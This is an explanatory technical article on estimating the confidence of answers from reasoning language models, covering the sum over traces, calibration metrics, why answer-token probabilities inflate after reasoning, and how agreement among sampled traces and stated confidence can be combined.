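# Uncertainty estimation for chain-of-thought and reasoning models

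## What is being estimated when an answer follows a long reasoning trace?

Uncertainty estimation for a language model means giving each answer a number that reflects how likely the answer is to be right. Users can then check the doubtful answers, pass them to a person, or use more computation on them.

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). To produce text, software draws one token from those probabilities, adds it to the text so far, and runs the network again. Because the draws are random, the same question can get different answers on different runs. Two settings, temperature and top-p, control how much the runs vary. Temperature flattens or sharpens the probabilities before each draw, and top-p limits the draw to the most likely tokens.

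Language models solve more multi-step problems when a prompt asks them to write out intermediate steps, which is called chain-of-thought prompting. Developers train reasoning models to do this by default, writing a long chain of intermediate text, the trace, before the final answer. The training often uses reinforcement learning that rewards final answers verified as correct. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 are early examples of reasoning models. In their traces, such models often try alternatives, verify results and backtrack, as *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes. A trace can take from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, according to OpenAI's developer guide, *Reasoning models*.

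### The sum over traces

Write x for the question, r for a trace and a for a final answer. The probability that the model ends at answer a is

p(a | x) = Σᵣ p(r | x) · p(a | x, r)

where the sum runs over every trace the model could write. Each trace contributes the probability of writing that trace, times the probability of giving answer a after it. Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, set out this view for chain-of-thought prompting, and Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026), in *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening*, apply it to reasoning models.

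Suppose a model could write only three traces for a question, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. After these traces, it would answer "36" with probability 0.98, 0.90 and 0.05, respectively. The total probability of answering 36 is then 0.49 + 0.27 + 0.01 = 0.77, compared with 0.98 after the most likely trace alone.

Real models have far too many traces to compute this sum. Each term is easy to compute because a trace's probability is the product of its token probabilities. But if the model had just two plausible choices at each of 1,000 tokens, the sum would have about 10³⁰¹ terms. Even a trace whose 1,000 tokens each have probability 0.9 has a total probability of only about 10⁻⁴⁶, so no single term dominates. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) points out that a model answering without thinking has a different distribution over answers, so the probability of its immediate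 answer can't replace the sum.

The remaining option is to sample several traces, let each run to its answer, and count how often each answer appears. If the true probability of an answer is 0.7, its share among ten traces has a standard error of about 0.14, and among a hundred about 0.05. Sampling takes a lot of compute for reasoning models because their traces can be long. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) allowed each trace up to 60,000 tokens.

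The answer distribution depends on both the model and its sampling settings, so changing the temperature changes it. Del and colleagues followed the developers' recommendations and ran gpt-oss-20b at temperature 1.0 and Qwen3-30B-A3B at 0.6. The distribution also depends on what counts as the same answer. This is simple for a number or a multiple-choice letter, but two programs can implement the same algorithm with different names and control flow. Counting exact strings would split their votes, an objection Arzhantsev and colleagues raise against plain voting. Most of the research avoids this problem by using questions with short, checkable answers.

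### Three quantities that go by the name of confidence

Suppose the correct answer to a question is 36. Over many runs, a model answers 36 in 60% of its traces, 40 in 30%, and other numbers in the rest.

A system that samples many traces and returns the most common answer will almost always return 36. Its user wants to know the chance that the model's most common answer is right. Del and colleagues study this target by sampling up to eight traces per question, taking the majority answer, and testing whether a score separates the questions where that answer is right from those where it is wrong. One such score is agreement, the share of traces that end in the majority answer. Agreement would be about 0.6 here, where the majority answer is correct. It would be just as high on a question where the model gave the same wrong answer in 60% of traces.

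Most people run a model once. If that run ends at 40, which is wrong, its confidence should be low, whatever the model answers on other runs. The target is now the correctness of this trace's answer, which is not random. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On Calibration of Large Language Models* that the best possible confidence in a single finished answer is either 1 or 0. Any value in between reflects the estimator's lack of information about whether the answer is correct.

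For an unfinished trace, the continuation value is the probability that the model will reach the correct answer from that point. Suppose the model has written half of its trace and has already misread a condition in the problem. The question and the text so far form a prefix. If 5 of 50 sampled continuations from that prefix, called rollouts, produce the correct answer, 36, the estimated continuation value is 0.1. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues, 2026) defines the whole distribution over answers at a prefix in the same way, as a sum over everything the model might still write, and estimates it with rollouts. Process reward models, which score each step of a trace, are often interpreted as estimating the continuation value.

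The continuation value connects the other quantities. At an empty prefix, it is the share of all runs that succeed, which is 0.6 in the example. Yang and colleagues call this the model's expected accuracy on the question (μ). At the end of a complete trace, it is the probability of writing the correct answer given that trace. This is usually close to 0 or 1, but it can fall in between because the answer itself is sampled. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues have a separate failure category for traces whose sampled answer is wrong even though the correct answer was the most probable at the end, and a separate success category for traces whose sampled answer is correct even though a wrong answer was the most probable.

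Expected accuracy is easy to confuse with the chance that one answer is right, and Yang and colleagues work out what the confusion costs. Let s be the stated or computed confidence, and let c be 1 if a sampled answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Averaged over the model's possible answers to one question,

average of (s − c)² = (s − μ)² + μ(1 − μ)

The left side is the squared error against single answers, and the first term on the right is the squared error against expected accuracy. The last term is the variance of correctness. It comes from the model's randomness, and no score that depends only on the question can remove it. With μ = 0.6 and s = 0.6, the error is zero against expected accuracy and 0.24 against single answers. Grading question-level scores against single answers therefore counts the model's randomness as error in the score.

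The reverse mistake also leads to poor predictions. Yang and colleagues predicted pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is right, on the competition problems of MATH-500. One predictor used the true correctness of a single sampled answer, and the other used the expected accuracy, estimated from 100 samples per question. For the model Qwen3-8B, the first predictor had a mean squared error of 0.054 at k = 1 and 0.154 at k = 64, while the second had an error of 0.0005 at k = 64. The first predictor does badly at k = 64 because a question that the model solves once in ten tries will usually yield a wrong answer on the first draw, yet 64 draws will almost certainly include a right one.

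### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration and discrimination are separate qualities of a score. Calibration is how closely reported probabilities match observed rates of correctness. If a score is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers given 0.8 are right. Discrimination is how well the score ranks correct answers above incorrect ones, regardless of its scale.

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. As Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, set it out, one sorts the answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and compares each bin's accuracy with its average confidence:

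ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

where nₘ is the number of answers in bin m and n the number of answers in all. Zero is perfect. For discrimination the common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores above a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. The Brier score is the mean of (s − c)² over all answers. Lower is better, and both calibration and discrimination affect it.

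These measures can differ widely even on a set of ten answers, seven of them correct. Model A reports 0.7 confidence on every answer, while Model B reports 0.95 on each correct answer and 0.85 on each wrong one.

| | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| Model B | 0.29 | 1 | 0.22 |

Model A's ten answers all fall in one bin, where average confidence and accuracy are both 0.7, so its ECE is zero. Its correct and incorrect answers all tie in confidence, so its AUROC is 0.5. Its Brier score is (7 × 0.3² + 3 × 0.7²) / 10 = 0.21. Model B's confidence is 0.05 below the true rate of 1 for its seven correct answers and 0.85 above the true rate of 0 for its three wrong ones, so its ECE is 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.85 = 0.29. Every correct answer ranks above every wrong one, so its AUROC is 1. Its Brier score is (7 × 0.05² + 3 × 0.85²) / 10, or about 0.22.

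Model A's average confidence matches its accuracy, but its confidence scores don't help identify the three errors. Model B's scores separate all three errors from the correct answers but greatly overstate its reliability. Their Brier scores are almost equal despite this difference, which is large in practice. A user who accepts only answers with confidence above 0.8 would reject all of Model A's answers, including seven correct ones, and accept all of Model B's, including the three wrong ones.

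Model B's fault is easier to repair. Given some answers with known outcomes, one can fit a rule that moves 0.95 up and 0.85 down without changing their order, which brings both the ECE and the Brier score towards zero. No such rule helps Model A, because it gave every answer the same score. This is a reason to prefer AUROC when comparing raw signals. Del and colleagues choose it because models often report confidence on a distorted scale and agreement among K traces can take only a few values. Another weakness of ECE is that it depends on the bins. If one bin covered everything from 0.8 to 1, Model B's ECE would drop from 0.29 to 0.22 with no change in its scores.

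The same split appears in measurements. In May 2025 Yoon and colleagues tested two 32-billion-parameter models without long reasoning on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions. GLM-4-0414 had the better ECE, 0.084 against 0.129 for Qwen2.5-Instruct, but the worse AUROC, 0.675 against 0.769. GLM-4-0414 also had the better Brier score, 0.137 against 0.176, but it answered more questions correctly, 81% against 72%, and accuracy alone affects the Brier score. A model that always reported its own average accuracy would have scored about 0.151 with GLM-4-0414's accuracy and 0.202 with Qwen2.5-Instruct's. Qwen2.5-Instruct's confidence added more information, improving on this baseline by about 0.026, compared with 0.014 for GLM-4-0414.

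AUROC can also mislead when a test mixes easy and hard questions. Suppose a model gets an easy question right in nine traces out of ten and a hard one right in one out of ten. A score of 0.9 for every trace on the easy question and 0.1 for every trace on the hard one has an AUROC of 0.90 over the twenty traces, even though it doesn't separate correct traces from incorrect ones within either question. Such a score is very useful for deciding which questions to hand to a person, but useless for choosing among traces on the same question. A reported AUROC therefore means little unless the reader knows which answers the researchers compared.

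If Model A's ten answers are ten runs on one question, then 0.7 is exactly the expected accuracy, and no question-level score could do better. The 0.21 is then entirely the variance term μ(1 − μ). If they are answers to ten different questions, the score doesn't help the user decide which ones to doubt.

### What each level of access allows

The choice of method depends heavily on what an outsider can access. With text alone, one can ask the model to state its confidence, count how often each answer appears across repeated samples, or study the wording of the trace if it is visible. With token probabilities, one can also score a single trace by how probable its tokens were and compute the probability of an answer after a given trace. With hidden states, the network's internal activations, one can train a probe, a small classifier that uses them to predict correctness. Yang and colleagues'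 probes use the model's activations on the question, before it has written anything, and take less computation than generating one token.

*Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026) classifies methods by the access to the model they require, by whether they score final answers or traces, and by what they compare these with, such as the model's own other answers or an external reference. When an agent acts over many steps, drawing several samples at each step multiplies the computation by the number of steps, which *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) considers rarely acceptable in interactive use. That paper also finds that most commercial interfaces expose neither token probabilities nor hidden states.

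OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for log-probabilities and the temperature and top-p settings whenever reasoning is on. Reasoning cannot be turned off on GPT-6 Astra, so log-probabilities are never available for that model. Developers can still sample it repeatedly, but they cannot adjust how much the samples vary.

Several services also withhold the trace. OpenAI's guide to reasoning models describes a summary that replaces the raw reasoning tokens and a count of those tokens, so trace length remains a possible signal. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, no setting returns the raw chain of thought. Claude Fable 5.2 returns no thinking text by default, and a different model writes the summaries that developers can request. Google's *Gemini thinking* likewise describes summaries of the model's raw thoughts. Summaries are a poor basis for judging doubt from wording,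 since the hesitations in them may be the summarizer's. Without the raw text, an outsider also cannot estimate the continuation value, because that requires cutting a trace at a chosen step and sampling rollouts from there.

Some commercial services are more open. DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* documents an interface that returns the chain of thought with the final answer. The older deepseek-reasoner model also returned the trace, but it did not support log-probabilities. Researchers who want all the signals together use open-weight models such as Qwen3 and gpt-oss, which they can run themselves.

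## Why does an answer look more certain after the model has reasoned?

After a model finishes its trace, the probabilities of its answer tokens multiply to p(a | x, r), the second factor in each term of the sum over traces. This product measures how likely the answer is given that one trace. It takes almost no compute, which makes it a convenient confidence score, but a user may want to know how often the model would reach the same answer across different traces.

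Suppose 60% of a model's traces for a question lead to answer A and 40% lead to answer B. At the end of each trace, the model assigns probability 0.99 to the answer that trace led to and 0.01 to the other. A user who runs the model once will almost always see an answer with probability 0.99, whether it is A or B. But averaged over traces, A's probability is 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01, or about 0.6. If A is correct, about four runs in ten give a wrong answer, usually with the same 0.99 as the right answers, so the score's AUROC on this question is about 0.5.

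Most of the uncertainty about the answer lies in which trace the model produces. Over all traces, the answer's entropy is 0.97 bits, almost that of a coin toss. After any one trace, it is 0.08 bits. Conditioning on the trace cannot raise the answer's entropy on average, and it lowers it whenever the answer depends on the trace, whether or not the traces are correct.

Much of the uncertainty can be concentrated at a few points in the trace. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) resampled continuations along a single text and looked for tokens whose replacement leads to a very different outcome. *Forking Fast* (2026) describes a distribution over outcomes that stays flat or drifts slowly for long stretches, then changes suddenly, sometimes at one token. In the example, the 60/40 split might arise at a word in the second line that settles how to read an ambiguous condition. By the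 time the model writes its answer, that word is part of the context and no longer counts as uncertain. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues call the series of answer distributions from the bare question to the finished trace an answer-distribution trajectory, and answer-token probability reflects only the last point of that series.

### The vision-language experiments

Welch, Konuk and Smith measured the effect in vision-language models in *The Cost of Reasoning* (March 2026). They ran four open-weight models with and without a prompt to think step by step: Gemma3-4B, InternVL3-9B, Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3-VL-32B. They also compared Qwen3-VL-8B with Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a version trained to reason. The questions came from MathVista (visual mathematics), MMMU-Pro-Vision (expert-level problems), OK-VQA (questions about pictures that need outside knowledge) and Oxford-IIIT Pet. The researchers used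 the pet images as a control because they expected reasoning to help little in recognizing a breed.

Welch and colleagues compared seven estimators. Five use the probabilities of the answer tokens: their product (sequence probability); perplexity, which corrects the product for length; the mean entropy across answer positions; and the average negative log-probability over ten sampled runs, with and without a length correction. The sixth compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no" when the model is asked whether it is confident in its answer. The seventh measures agreement among ten samples.

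Their main metric is the prediction rejection ratio, which measures how quickly the error rate falls as one discards the least confident answers. A ratio of 0 matches discarding answers in a random order, and 1 matches a perfect order. Each cell in the table lists the ratios for Qwen3-VL-8B without reasoning, with prompted reasoning, and in its Thinking version, in that order.

| Dataset | Sequence probability | Yes/no confidence | Agreement |
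|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | 0.432 / 0.219 / 0.011 | 0.473 / 0.557 / 0.291 | 0.345 / 0.684 / 0.767 |
| MMMU-Pro-Vision | 0.450 / 0.123 / 0.357 | 0.380 / 0.409 / 0.112 | 0.107 / 0.434 / 0.455 |
| OK-VQA | 0.525 / 0.241 / 0.110 | 0.465 / 0.441 / 0.190 | 0.436 / 0.478 / 0.502 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 0.710 / 0.231 / 0.120 | 0.709 / 0.314 / 0.538 | 0.525 / 0.264 / 0.223 |

On MathVista, accuracy rose from 63.6% without reasoning to 70.4% when the model was prompted to reason and 80.3% for the Thinking model, while sequence probability went from ranking answers usefully to ranking them almost at random. In all sixteen combinations of the four prompted models and four datasets, sequence probability ranked answers worse after reasoning, by 0.082 to 0.635.

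Agreement improved in all twelve cases outside the pet images and worsened in all four pet-image cases. These changes did not follow changes in accuracy. Prompted reasoning made all four models less accurate on OK-VQA, yet agreement ranked their answers better, while three of the four models became more accurate on the pet images even though agreement ranked their answers worse. The comparison between agreement and sequence probability is also not exactly equivalent, because agreement ranks majority answers and sequence probability ranks single ones. Agreement was not always the best score either. With prompted reasoning on MathVista, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL reached 0.711 with yes/no confidence and 0.501 with agreement.

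Reasoning also made sequence probability worse calibrated in thirteen of the sixteen cases and agreement better calibrated in all sixteen. For InternVL3-9B on MathVista, for example, the expected calibration error (ECE) of sequence probability rose from 0.047 to 0.200. Agreement could still be badly overconfident after reasoning. Gemma3-4B answered about a fifth of the MMMU-Pro-Vision questions correctly, and its agreement had an ECE of 0.542.

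Averaging negative log-probabilities over ten runs also uses several traces, but it usually lost much of its ranking ability because the average doesn't reflect whether the runs agree. Each run contributes the log-probability of its own answer, so in the 60/40 example the average is about −log 0.99 whether all ten runs end in A or split between A and B.

### Trace length and answer mentions

Welch and colleagues call their explanation implicit answer conditioning. As a trace converges on a conclusion, the preceding text makes the answer easy to predict, so the model assigns its tokens high probabilities whether or not the conclusion is right.

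Longer text does not in itself appear to inflate the probabilities. Welch and colleagues correlated each confidence score with the number of reasoning tokens, controlling for correctness, and found that longer traces went with lower confidence. They also counted how often the final answer appeared within the trace. More mentions went with higher answer-token probabilities, even among wrong answers, but agreement and yes/no confidence were almost unrelated to the count.

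A correlation doesn't show which variable influences the other, so they also edited the traces. On 3,900 OK-VQA questions where Qwen3-VL-8B's trace contained its final answer, they masked every exact occurrence of the answer and recomputed the probability of the same answer. The rejection ratio of sequence probability rose from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 the model achieved without reasoning. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. This is the paper's strongest evidence because the answers, and therefore the accuracy, stayed fixed.

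The same edit had a much smaller effect on MathVista, raising the ratio from 0.115 to 0.200, still well below the 0.522 measured without reasoning. Random masking pushed the MathVista ratio below zero. Welch and colleagues suggest that masking can remove steps that a mathematical solution needs. They also argue that a trace can imply an answer without stating it word for word, which would leave much of the conditioning in place.

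They report that the probability of the eventual answer climbs at almost the same rate in correct and incorrect traces on MathVista. Equal average rises would not worsen a ranking by themselves, since adding 0.1 to every score leaves the order unchanged. Uneven rises must therefore be what worsens it. Mentions of the answer are one cause of uneven rises, and the upper limit of 1 is probably another, because scores near it are so close together that small differences decide their order.

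### How far the explanation carries over to text

The rise in probability also occurs without images. Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, gave seven language models the questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and asked for the letter of the answer, either alone or after reasoning. All seven gave their chosen option a higher average probability after reasoning, and the increase was larger for wrong choices. This may be partly because the probabilities of right choices start closer to 1 and have less room to rise.

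ECE rose for five of the seven models (from 0.11 to 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B) and fell slightly for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Fu and colleagues then kept only the questions on which a model chose the same option with and without reasoning. Accuracy on these questions is the same in both conditions, so only the probabilities can change the ECE. ECE still rose, this time for all seven models, including GPT-4o (from 0.07 to 0.09).

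In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model trained on the output of a larger reasoning model. On MMLU, reasoning raised its accuracy from 54.6% to 77.4% and cut the entropy over the answer options from 80.7 to 10.6 on the paper's scale. The AUROC of its answer probabilities fell from 0.718 to 0.642. After reasoning, the DeepSeek model was more certain than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with half the entropy, but less accurate, since Llama reached 91.6%.

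Their wider test, on factual questions and news summaries, gave a weaker result. AUROC fell in 440 of 768 combinations (57%) of model, dataset, prompt, grading rule and detection method, not far above the 50% expected if rises and falls were equally likely. Perplexity got worse in 64 of its 96 combinations. EigenScore and SelfCheckGPT-NLI, which compare several sampled answers, got worse in 48 and 56. They held up somewhat better than perplexity but, unlike agreement in the vision-language study, did not steadily improve.

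*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) provides evidence from larger reasoning models. In models that answered directly, answer-token probabilities separated right from wrong answers with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.53 to 0.65 for confidence stated on a labelled scale. In two reasoning models, Gemini Flash 3 and the thinking mode of Qwen3-235B, stated confidence did better than answer-token probabilities in four of seven comparisons, and correctness explained a median of only 0.6% of the variation in answer-token confidence. The two groups also differ in models and question sets, so the contrast suggests but does not establish that reasoning causes the difference. Kumaran attributes the difference to uncertainty being spread along the reasoning trace instead of concentrated at the answer token, which fits the forking pattern.

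Text-only traces also converge on an answer before they end, as implicit answer conditioning requires. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) tracked the answer's probability step by step in gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4, on mathematics, logic puzzles and science questions. In gpt-oss-20b's traces for MATH-500, the probability was mostly close to either its level without reasoning or its final level. Across the models, it generally jumped from the first level to the second well before the end of the trace, and then stayed above the midpoint between them in every trace.

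The size of the rise depends on the kind of model. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) found mostly flat curves in instruction-tuned models, clear increases in models distilled from reasoning models, and mixed behaviour in other reasoning models. A flat curve means the model already favoured its answer before the trace began, so the trace added little. The increases in distilled models match the larger drop in entropy that Cheng and colleagues measured in their distilled model.

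Other results suggest that answer probabilities after reasoning still carry some information about correctness, contrary to a strong version of the explanation. In *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2025) tested nine models of 1 to 9 billion parameters on samples balanced equally between right and wrong answers. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, p(a | x, r) had an average ECE of 0.484, close to the 0.5 that would result from giving every answer a score of 1. But it still distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.607 on GSM8K and 0.739 on the harder MATH problems. *How Chain-of-Thought Works?* (2025) likewise reports that correct answers have lower entropy than incorrect ones, although reasoning concentrates the distribution overall.

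Fu and colleagues also describe a case that the explanation doesn't cover. Asked which option is not a symptom of anaphylaxis, a model wrote that bradycardia is a symptom and then chose bradycardia, the correct answer. The model gave that answer a probability about ten percentage points higher than it did without reasoning, even though the trace had argued against it. One example is weak evidence, but it suggests that something besides convergence on a conclusion can raise the probability. Fu, Cheng and Kumaran compared probabilities without editing the traces, so their text-only results are better evidence that reasoning inflates the probability than of why it does.

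### Remedies and their costs

Recalibrating 0.99 to 0.6 would fix the average confidence in the 60/40 example, but every run would still get the same score.

Masking answer mentions takes one more pass through the network but doesn't require generating new text. It requires the raw trace and token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. The answer must also be distinctive enough to find, since a lone digit or option letter can appear in a trace for many reasons. Even after masking, the trace can still contain information about the answer. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) studies traces written to fit an answer fixed in advance, and measures how much the trace reduces the answer's surprisal (its negative log-probability). This measure is meant to catch information that remains after the obvious words are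 removed.

*TrAC* (2026) keeps the trace intact and asks for the answer again. In its example, a trace reaches x − 2 = 8 and the model returns 8, which may have a high probability because 8 already appears in the trace. When the cue "The final answer is" is added, the model gives 10. A trained classifier uses the mismatch between the two answers, along with token probabilities, to score the original answer. This helps detect answers that don't follow from the trace, but it requires a few extra tokens and some labelled training data. If the trace itself contains an error, such as a misread equation, the model could return the same wrong answer twice.

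Other methods also use probabilities from the trace. *CoT-UQ* (2025) includes the probabilities of keywords extracted from the reasoning steps. When choosing among several traces, *PiCSAR* (2025) adds the trace's log-probability, log p(r | x), to the answer's, log p(a | x, r). In the 60/40 example, the answer term is the same for every trace, so the trace term alone would determine the choice.

Averaging over traces addresses the problem directly. As Arzhantsev and colleagues formulate it, one samples K traces and averages the probability of the same answer after each:

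p(a | x) ≈ (1/K) Σᵢ p(a | x, rᵢ)

With six traces ending in A and four in B, the average probability of A is (6 × 0.99 + 4 × 0.01) / 10 = 0.598. Counting answers gives 0.6 without token probabilities, so averaging adds almost nothing when each trace puts nearly all the probability on one answer. Most of the computation goes into sampling the traces. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking wrote an average of 1,373 reasoning tokens per MathVista question, so ten traces take nearly 14,000 tokens to check an answer about one token long. Running the traces in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the computation.

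Li and colleagues tried to approximate the sum over traces from a single trace. Their method works backwards from the answer, using the network's attention weights to find up to ten tokens that most influenced it. It then replaces these tokens one at a time with plausible alternatives, making about seven versions, and adds up the resulting probabilities. On MATH, this improved calibration, cutting the ECE from 0.437 to 0.258, but made the ranking slightly worse, lowering the AUROC from 0.739 to 0.695. Agreement among five full samples did better on both measures, with an ECE of 0.158 and an AUROC of 0.795.

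## What does agreement among several traces tell us?

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced self-consistency in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. The method prompts a model to reason step by step, samples K traces, extracts the final answer from each, and returns the most common answer.

An example in "Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models" asks for the distance between a cyclist's two stops on a 60-mile trip, one after 20 miles and the other 15 miles before the end. When Google's PaLM-540B always chose the most likely next token, it answered 40. Two sampled traces both gave the correct answer, 25. On GSM8K, taking the majority answer over 40 traces raised the model's accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4%. Weighting each vote by its trace's length-adjusted probability made little difference, giving 74.1%, because these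 probabilities were similar for all traces.

Wang and colleagues hypothesized that correct reasoning traces reach the same answer even when their steps differ, while incorrect traces spread across different answers. If so, agreement, meaning the share of traces that give the most common answer, can serve as a confidence score for that answer. On GSM8K, they found that agreement was highly correlated with accuracy, and they proposed using low agreement as a sign that a model doesn't know the answer. They also found that most of the gain in accuracy comes from the first five or ten traces, which is one reason to stop sampling early.

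### Grouping answers by meaning

Self-consistency needs answers that software can match. Suppose we sample ten answers to the question of why a bridge closed. Six give a flood as the cause and four give an earthquake, all in different words. Exact matching finds ten different answers, so agreement is 0.1, although the model gave only two explanations.

Semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed for this problem, measures uncertainty over meanings. A second model, trained to judge whether one statement follows from another, compares the samples. Two answers go into the same group if each entails the other. With p_c as the share of samples in group c, the score is

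H = −Σ_c p_c log p_c

In the bridge example, grouping reduces the entropy from 3.32 bits to 0.97. The result depends on the entailment judgments. "A flood in March" entails "a flood", but not the reverse, so a strict comparison would put the two answers in separate groups and overstate the uncertainty.

For numbers and option letters, grouping adds little. In *When Models Hesitate*, Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) skipped it and used the entropy of the extracted answers, which they call answer instability. They sampled five answers to each of 130 prompts from GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, without long reasoning. When all five answers matched, the majority answer was wrong in 40 of 421 cases (9.5%). When any answer differed, it was wrong in 61 of 99 (61.6%). Disagreement was therefore a strong warning of error, but 40 of the 101 errors occurred when all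 five answers matched.

AUROC ranged from 0.643 for GPT-4o to 0.799 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, almost the same as for semantic entropy. Arana and colleagues implemented semantic entropy with exact matching, which makes the two scores nearly identical by design, so this result doesn't show how they compare on free text. Their best AUROC, 0.963, came from prompts such as "List 3 colors as a JSON array", where the extracted "answer" was whether the output met the constraint. A user who can check that already knows which outputs are wrong and doesn't need the score to find them.

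### Agreement and stated confidence in reasoning models

Del and colleagues carried out the most direct test on reasoning models in March 2026. They ran gpt-oss-20b at high reasoning effort, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-8B on 17 tasks. The three mathematical tasks were GSM8K, the AIME competition problems from 2024 and 2025, and the mathematics part of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options. Eight tasks covered other STEM subjects, including GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions with four options each. Six covered the humanities, in which they included law, business and psychology.

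For each question, the researchers generated a pool of ten traces, each ending in an answer and a stated confidence. They then repeatedly drew K traces per question from the pool, without replacement, and calculated AUROC over the questions in each task. The reported figures are averages over these bootstrap draws, weighting every model and task equally. The researchers compared agreement among traces with the average stated confidence of the traces that gave the majority answer. They also tested an equally weighted sum of the two.

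| AUROC | Stated confidence, 1 trace | Stated confidence, 8 traces | Agreement, 2 traces | Agreement, 8 traces | Sum, 2 traces | Sum, 8 traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.713 | 0.814 | 0.706 | 0.794 | 0.842 | 0.884 |
| Other STEM | 0.738 | 0.783 | 0.666 | 0.755 | 0.802 | 0.820 |
| Humanities | 0.685 | 0.726 | 0.633 | 0.713 | 0.749 | 0.770 |

In all three areas, the sum did better with two traces than either signal alone did with eight. Going from one stated confidence to the two-trace sum added 0.129 in mathematics and 0.064 in each of the other two areas. Six more traces then added 0.042 in mathematics and about 0.02 elsewhere. The second trace improved only the confidence score. Accuracy stayed the same, at 89.6% in mathematics, because the method picks an answer at random when the two differ. The two-trace sum also did better than having the model reread its trace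 and judge it.

Suppose two traces give the same answer with stated confidences of 0.9 and 0.7. Agreement is 1 and average stated confidence is 0.8, so the equally weighted sum is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. If the answers differ, agreement is 0.5 and the tie is broken at random. The score is then 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.7 if the answer with confidence 0.9 is picked, and 0.6 if the other is. These scores are for ranking answers and aren't calibrated probabilities.

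With equal weights, a disagreeing pair can outrank an agreeing pair only if its stated confidence is more than 0.5 higher. Models rarely differ that much in the confidence they state, so the sum mostly puts agreeing pairs first and uses stated confidence to order the pairs within each group. This helps explain why Del and colleagues found almost the same AUROC over a wide range of weights. It also shows what two-trace agreement lacks on its own. It has only two values, 1 and 0.5, so it leaves all agreeing pairs tied. For such a score,

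AUROC = ½ + ½ × (share of correct answers with agreement − share of wrong answers with agreement)

The 0.706 in mathematics therefore means that the two traces agreed about 41 percentage points more often when the returned answer was correct than when it was wrong.

Stated confidence generally did better than agreement, but AIME is an exception. With two traces, agreement reached 0.826 there and stated confidence 0.672; with eight, they reached 0.900 and 0.817. Agreement also did better in law at both sample sizes, and slightly better in physics and engineering with eight traces. On AIME and in law, agreement from eight traces was slightly better than the two-trace sum.

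The AIME figures are unreliable because gpt-oss-20b solved about 96% of the 60 problems with a single trace, so its AUROC depends on two or three wrong answers. The bootstrap draws vary the traces but not the questions, so the published intervals leave out the uncertainty from having so few problems. AIME nevertheless makes up a third of the mathematics average. On the other two mathematics tasks, the two-trace sum only matched stated confidence from eight traces (0.855 against 0.849 on MMLU-Pro and 0.777 against 0.775 on GSM8K), which is still a good result for a quarter as many traces.

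Del and colleagues attribute the benefit of combining the signals to their weak correlation. They measured Kendall's τ, which compares how two scores order the same questions. The correlation between agreement and stated confidence was lowest with few traces and in mathematics, where the sum helped most, and it rose as they added traces. This is consistent with the signals carrying different information, but it is not strong evidence, because agreement between two traces is a coarse, noisy score that would correlate weakly even with another measure of the same thing. The AUROC gains from combining the signals are better evidence.

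### Does longer reasoning weaken agreement?

Del and colleagues also compared gpt-oss-20b at high and low reasoning effort on mathematics, physics and psychology, using the same token budget. Agreement was a markedly weaker signal of uncertainty at high effort, while stated confidence remained a strong one. Low-effort traces are shorter, so the same budget allows more of them and gives a finer measure of agreement. The result is relevant when the budget is fixed, but it doesn't show that a long trace is less informative than a short one.

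Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, instead kept the number of traces equal, sampling eight answers per problem with thinking mode on and eight with it off. The samples came from the 8- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, which use the same weights in both modes. On MATH-500, agreement had an AUROC of 0.918 with thinking and 0.952 without it for the smaller model, and 0.939 and 0.956 for the larger. On four other benchmarks combined, the gap was about 0.06 for both models. The difference is modest, and agreement did better without thinking on only three of the five benchmarks taken separately.

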